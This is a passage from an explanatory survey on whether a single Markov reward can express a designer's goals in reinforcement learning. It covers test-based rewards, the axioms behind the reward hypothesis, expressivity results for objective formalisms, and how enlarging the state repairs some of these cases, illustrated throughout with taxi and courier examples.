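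*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) similarly separates requirements from hints, but does not cite the micro-objective paper. The designer writes two kinds of test for a trajectory. *Pass-fail tests* define the task, and the aim is a policy that always passes all of them. *Indicative tests* return numbers, such as speed, and only guide learning.

The agent learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories:

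1. If both trajectories pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass the same number, the one that passes a test with a lower past success rate is better.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the indicative tests decide.

One neural network learns to assign each trajectory a return that agrees with these comparisons, and a second divides that return into rewards for single steps. The agent then trains on those rewards.

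The first rule avoids the problem with the maze. If the only pass-fail test is reaching the goal within 12 steps, the direct route ties with the route through the landmark, so the comparison doesn't favour the detour.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using ten training runs for each task. With the learning algorithm SAC, it matched or beat the benchmark's hand-written rewards, though it was slower at first. With PPO, it did about as well on some tasks and much worse on others. In one task, a two-legged robot had to run at a set speed with its body upright and above a minimum height. The hand-written reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness, but the robot trained on it still failed to stay high enough. The robot trained on tests met all three requirements at the same speed, although its movements were less steady.

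The two kinds of test aren't fully separate, because the network that learns the return receives only the results of the indicative tests. If a taxi's indicative tests measured only distance to the destination, trips with and without a passenger could give the network identical inputs. The learned reward then couldn't require the pick-up, even if there were a pass-fail test for it. In the running task, Yu and colleagues also gave each requirement an indicative test, so the network had the information it needed.

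## What a single reward function can express

A designer can often put the stages of a task into one reward. In the taxi task, the designer records who is aboard in the state and rewards delivery, and a reward machine does the same for longer sequences. Lexicographic orders and limits on probabilities are harder to reduce to one number, so it isn't obvious that a single Markov reward can express everything a designer knows about a task.

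The *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. It implies that every goal has some reward function that expresses it.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a designer's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, such as a 90% chance of one trip and a 10% chance of another. One policy is better than another if, from some time onward, it always produces the better lottery. Their theorem has five conditions:

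- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two lotteries, though they may be equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
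- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ, which can depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. They guarantee that some utility function u gives each history a number and that the designer ranks lotteries by their average utility. The fifth condition makes it possible to divide this utility into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if they fit

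u(a step, then h) = r(step) + γ(step) u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and r depends only on the step. The discount factor can vary between steps, which makes this slightly more general than the usual J.

Without the fifth condition, the hypothesis is true for an uninteresting reason. The designer could set the reward for each step to the change in u it causes, and these rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing the rewards could require remembering everything that has happened so far.

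### The taxi under the five conditions

Suppose the taxi's designer gives a history a utility of 1 if the taxi arrives after picking up the passenger and 0 otherwise, and ranks lotteries by their average utility. The first four conditions then hold, but whether the fifth holds depends on what each step's record contains.

Suppose each step records only the taxi's location and action. On their own, "drive to the destination" and "stay here" both have a utility of 0. After a pick-up, driving to the destination has a utility of 1, while staying still has a utility of 0. The condition fails because multiplying a gap of 0 by any factor γ cannot give a gap of 1.

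If each step also records who is aboard, the designer can assign a utility of 1 to arriving with a passenger, regardless of the earlier steps. Adding a pick-up at the start then no longer changes the difference in utility, so the condition holds with γ = 1. The arrival step can have a discount factor of 0, which ends the task.

Other ways of writing the task fail other conditions. Li and Czarnecki's order for the taxi fails completeness because it does not rank some pairs of policies, such as one that scores (0.9, 0.8) on the two stages and one that scores (0.8, 0.9).

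A limit on an expected total can violate both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The earlier rule that the taxi must make at least 95% of its pick-ups also violates both. The designer prefers always making the pick-up to taking the direct route, because the direct route breaks the rule. Independence requires this preference to hold when each policy is followed only 5% of the time and the taxi makes the pick-up the other 95%. Mixing leaves the first policy unchanged. The direct-route mixture makes exactly 95% of pick-ups, which the rule allows, and scores slightly higher for arrival, so the designer prefers it instead.

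The designer's preferences violate continuity. Let A be the policy that skips 5% of pick-ups, B the one that skips none, and C the direct route. The designer prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. No such mixture exists, because even a small chance of C breaks the rule and makes the mixture worse than B.

Hausner (1953), cited by Bowling and colleagues, dropped the continuity condition and obtained a list of utilities instead of one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes an axiomatic framework for lexicographic decision processes.

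### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is Enough* that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. On this view, a designer need not make memory, planning or finding a landmark a separate goal, because an agent has a reason to learn whatever it needs to earn reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that multi-objective rewards are necessary. In Subramani and colleagues' summary, the reply is that a single reward is insufficient for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence.

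The theorem about preferences gives the first side a strong argument. If a designer's preferences satisfy the first four conditions, one number per history is enough to represent them, however many concerns they include. The second side can reply that designers have goals that break these conditions, such as keeping the chance of a collision below a limit.

The two positions are partly compatible, because Silver and colleagues are mainly concerned with an agent's abilities, while Vamplew and colleagues are also concerned with how it uses them. A taxi rewarded only for reaching its destination could become an excellent driver and still leave every passenger behind. Its skill would support the first position, but its designer would have the problem that concerns Vamplew and colleagues.

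*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds evidence from biology to the case against a single reward. It cites findings that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features instead of one common error, and that artificial agents made of several competing "selves" outperformed single-reward agents in complex, changing environments. These findings mainly concern training signals. They suggest that several signals may help an agent learn, but a designer could still judge the resulting behaviour by one number.

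*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing reward with goals and constraints within the options framework. One of its arguments is that no known hierarchical decomposition of value functions solves a sparse-reward problem as large as the video game Zelda. Even if this objection to reward as a basis for planning is right, a single reward might still rank the policies correctly.

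### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express when the environment and the definition of its state are fixed. In one kind of task, the designer names a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make exactly those policies optimal. For example, in a grid where the state is the agent's position, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" if the agent may choose the direction.

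A smaller case has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. The same problem arises for a courier robot that can enter a building by the front or back door but must leave by the same door. If the state inside the building doesn't record which door the robot used, and using the front door both ways and using the back door both ways are both optimal, then either door is optimal on the way in and on the way out. Entering by the front and leaving by the back is therefore optimal too.

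This task fails the fifth condition because entering by the front makes leaving by the front better, while entering by the back makes it worse, and no single factor γ of 0 or more can produce both effects. Recording the entry door in the state and rewarding the robot for leaving by the same door solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and colleagues later used a similar construction to resolve their own example.

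Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. If the designer only forbids using the back door both times, a penalty of 1 for each use of that door is enough. The four policies then score 0, −1, −1 and −2, with the forbidden one lowest. But a perfect learner will always use the front door, so the reward doesn't express that the two policies that use the back door once are just as acceptable.

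For a known environment, their algorithm determines in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, constructs one. It uses linear programming to look for a reward under which the acceptable policies outperform policies that differ from one of them in a single action. In tests with randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting had some tasks that no reward could express, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both.

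The original theorem is that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates it as holding for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, the designer can accept only the first action, only the second, or both, and a Markov reward can express all three choices.

### Trade-offs, risk and possibilities

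Like Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and Abate (2024, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*) require a reward to reproduce the ranking of all policies, not just to make one chosen policy optimal.

Their first theorem is that several objectives reduce to a single reward only if some weighted sum of them ranks policies as the designer does. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes lexicographic orders, ranking policies by their worst objective or by how many thresholds they meet, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

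Suppose a taxi firm has one taxi for two districts and judges its service by the worse-served district. The table shows each district's chance of getting the taxi on a given day.

| Policy | District 1 | District 2 | Worse-served district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve district 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always serve district 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared route | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin each day to choose a district | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

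Under any single reward, the coin toss scores the average of the first two policies, so if both score less than the shared route, the coin toss does too. But the firm ranks the coin toss above the shared route.

Skalse and Abate's second result concerns risk. A designer may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. For this one choice, the designer can count the 11 as 9, which lowers the gamble's average to 4.5. In a longer task, how much a gain matters may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward can't account for that total unless the state records it.

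They prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled version of the other, possibly with a constant added. The designer therefore can't replace the reward with one whose total is, say, the logarithm of the original total. The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory. In an environment where many of them are impossible, such a replacement may exist, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

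The third class consists of *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". For a taxi in a known city, the designer can penalize every street from which the taxi couldn't get back. In a city with different one-way streets, the same penalties would be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task of this kind in one given environment. They also prove that no single ordinary reward can express such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

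### Objectives on different clocks

A Markovian reward function may be unable to express even a simple sum of objectives if they discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

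| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it again decides to play once before working. As a result it never works, which is the worst plan in the table.

Subtasks can similarly discount future rewards at different rates. A taxi might have one objective for fares, with a steep discount, and another for keeping the engine in good condition, with a much smaller one. If the designer adds the two together, the taxi may keep putting off the garage to take one more fare.

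Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each objective is consistent by itself, and the combination ranks two prospects equally whenever every objective does. If the discount factors can differ, no Markov combination of the objectives can always rank choices today as it will rank them tomorrow. The problem disappears when the discount factors are equal.

Multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step fixes this problem. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Playing again before working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work. This method adds only one number per objective to the state.

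This makes the agent keep to its original plan, but it also means that the agent's initial preferences determine everything it does later. Pitis suggests gradually reducing the old weights if later preferences should also count.

### Seventeen ways to write an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 *formalisms*, or ways of writing objectives, by the policy rankings each can produce. They call one formalism at least as *expressive* as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

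No formalism in the following group can replace another, because each can produce a ranking that the other four can't:

- Linear temporal logic gives every policy a score of 0 or 1 if nothing is left to chance, so the designer can't rank fast delivery above slow delivery and slow delivery above none.
- Limit average reward uses the average reward per step in the long run. It ignores any difference that is confined to the first part of a task, however long that part is.
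- Reward machines can remember stages, but a tiny change in the policy can only make a tiny difference to the score. In temporal logic, a robot with a 0.001 chance of breaking a decoration at each step scores 0 on "never break one", because it will eventually do so, while a robot with no such chance scores 1.
- Outer nonlinear Markov rewards apply a function to J, for example giving 1 if J is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The designer can thus ask for a minimum without rewarding anything beyond it.
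- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a charge that depends on the policy's action probabilities, much like the penalty for leaving a prior policy.

A direct ranking of all policies is the most expressive formalism, since by definition it can express any ordering of them. Just below it are two formalisms, each of which can express orderings that the other can't. One assigns each policy any number the designer likes, so it can distinguish policies that differ only in states they never reach. The other gives each policy a list of expected returns and ranks the lists in any order. It can't distinguish such policies, but it can express some lexicographic orders that no assignment of single numbers can reproduce.

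Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general, though they did not study this. Their proof for lists of returns may use a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. Dietterich's taxi, with 500 states and six actions, would need 1.5 million rewards. An arbitrary order over such lists also gives a learning method little guidance, because two nearly identical lists can be far apart in the ranking.

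Some results lower in the hierarchy have a similar practical weakness. One proof gives each trajectory a different return and then uses a function to recover the trajectory from that return. This can require unlimited precision, which no computer has.

The comparison assumes stationary policies, and some of the results change when policies have memory. Suppose two couriers each enter by either of two doors half the time and leave by either door half the time. One always leaves by the door it entered, and the other never does. Every step is equally common under both policies, but a reward machine can distinguish them. A formalism that depends only on how often each step occurs can express every ranking of stationary policies that a reward machine can, but not every such ranking of policies with memory.

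### Where micro-objectives would fall

The 17 formalisms do not include micro-objectives. The comparison covers only complete rankings, so Li and Czarnecki's partial order for the taxi would not qualify. But suppose the designer completes the order and sets the score of any micro-objective that never starts.

The scores then depend only on how likely each history is, so micro-objectives can't distinguish policies that produce the same lottery over histories. This makes them less expressive than a direct ranking of policies. Within a fixed time limit, they can express any ranking of those lotteries. The designer can write one micro-objective for every possible complete history, so that the list of scores describes the whole lottery, and then put the lists in any order. In principle, this makes micro-objectives about as expressive as the orderings of lists near the top of the hierarchy. For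 tasks with a time limit, it also works for policies with memory.

The construction is useless in practice because a 100-step task with six actions has 6¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, a 78-digit number, even before counting states. The case for micro-objectives rests on much shorter lists with simple orders, such as a minimum probability for each of a few events. These can express things that a single reward can't, and linear programming can handle many of them when the environment is known.

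### What a larger state can repair

The usual reply to these results is that the state contained too little information. This is correct for anything that depends on what has happened so far in the same run.

| What the designer wants | What the state must record | Can one Markov reward then express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-up before arrival | Who is aboard | Yes |
| Delivery within 100 steps | Time elapsed | Yes |
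| Leaving by the same door | The door used | Yes |
| A sum of objectives with different discounts | One weight per objective | Yes |
| The average utility of each run's total reward | Rewards so far | Yes |
| Always being able to return | Whether return is possible | Yes, if the designer knows the map |
| Pick-ups on at least 95% of trips | No record is enough | No |
| The best result for the worse-served district | No record is enough | No |

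The last two rows fail because, if an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected return is the average of theirs under any reward and with any amount of memory. But the firm with two districts ranks the coin toss above both policies. More memory doesn't help because it records only the current run, while the firm's ranking depends on the average over all possible runs.

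A larger state can also recover the best policy without recovering the whole ranking of policies. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus 3 times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1.

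The agent therefore has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and recommend a larger state. If the state records the first reward, a reward for choosing the opposite makes this policy optimal. But the designer's ranking also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 1 scores 1, but an even chance of either scores 0.75, which is lower than both. Any expected reward would rank the gamble between the two certain totals.

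Sometimes the designer can replace a limit on probability with a condition on a single run. If the same taxi makes 1,000 trips, the designer can treat them as one task, count the pick-ups and reward the taxi only if there are at least 950. This is a different requirement, because a taxi that makes each pick-up with probability 0.95 will fall short of 950 almost half the time.

The remaining cases matter only to the extent that designers really want them. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the more expressive formalisms may offer little if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity. The 95% rule for the taxi supports this view. Its designer probably wants the taxi to pick up every passenger it can, and a reward for each delivery expresses that better than a rule that makes it optimal to abandon one passenger in 20.

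A legal limit on the chance of a collision is harder to replace with a penalty. The penalty that keeps the risk just below the limit depends on the environment, which the designer may not know. In the investment example, no penalty made the right mixture of plans the only optimal choice, but a cap on the risk specified it directly.
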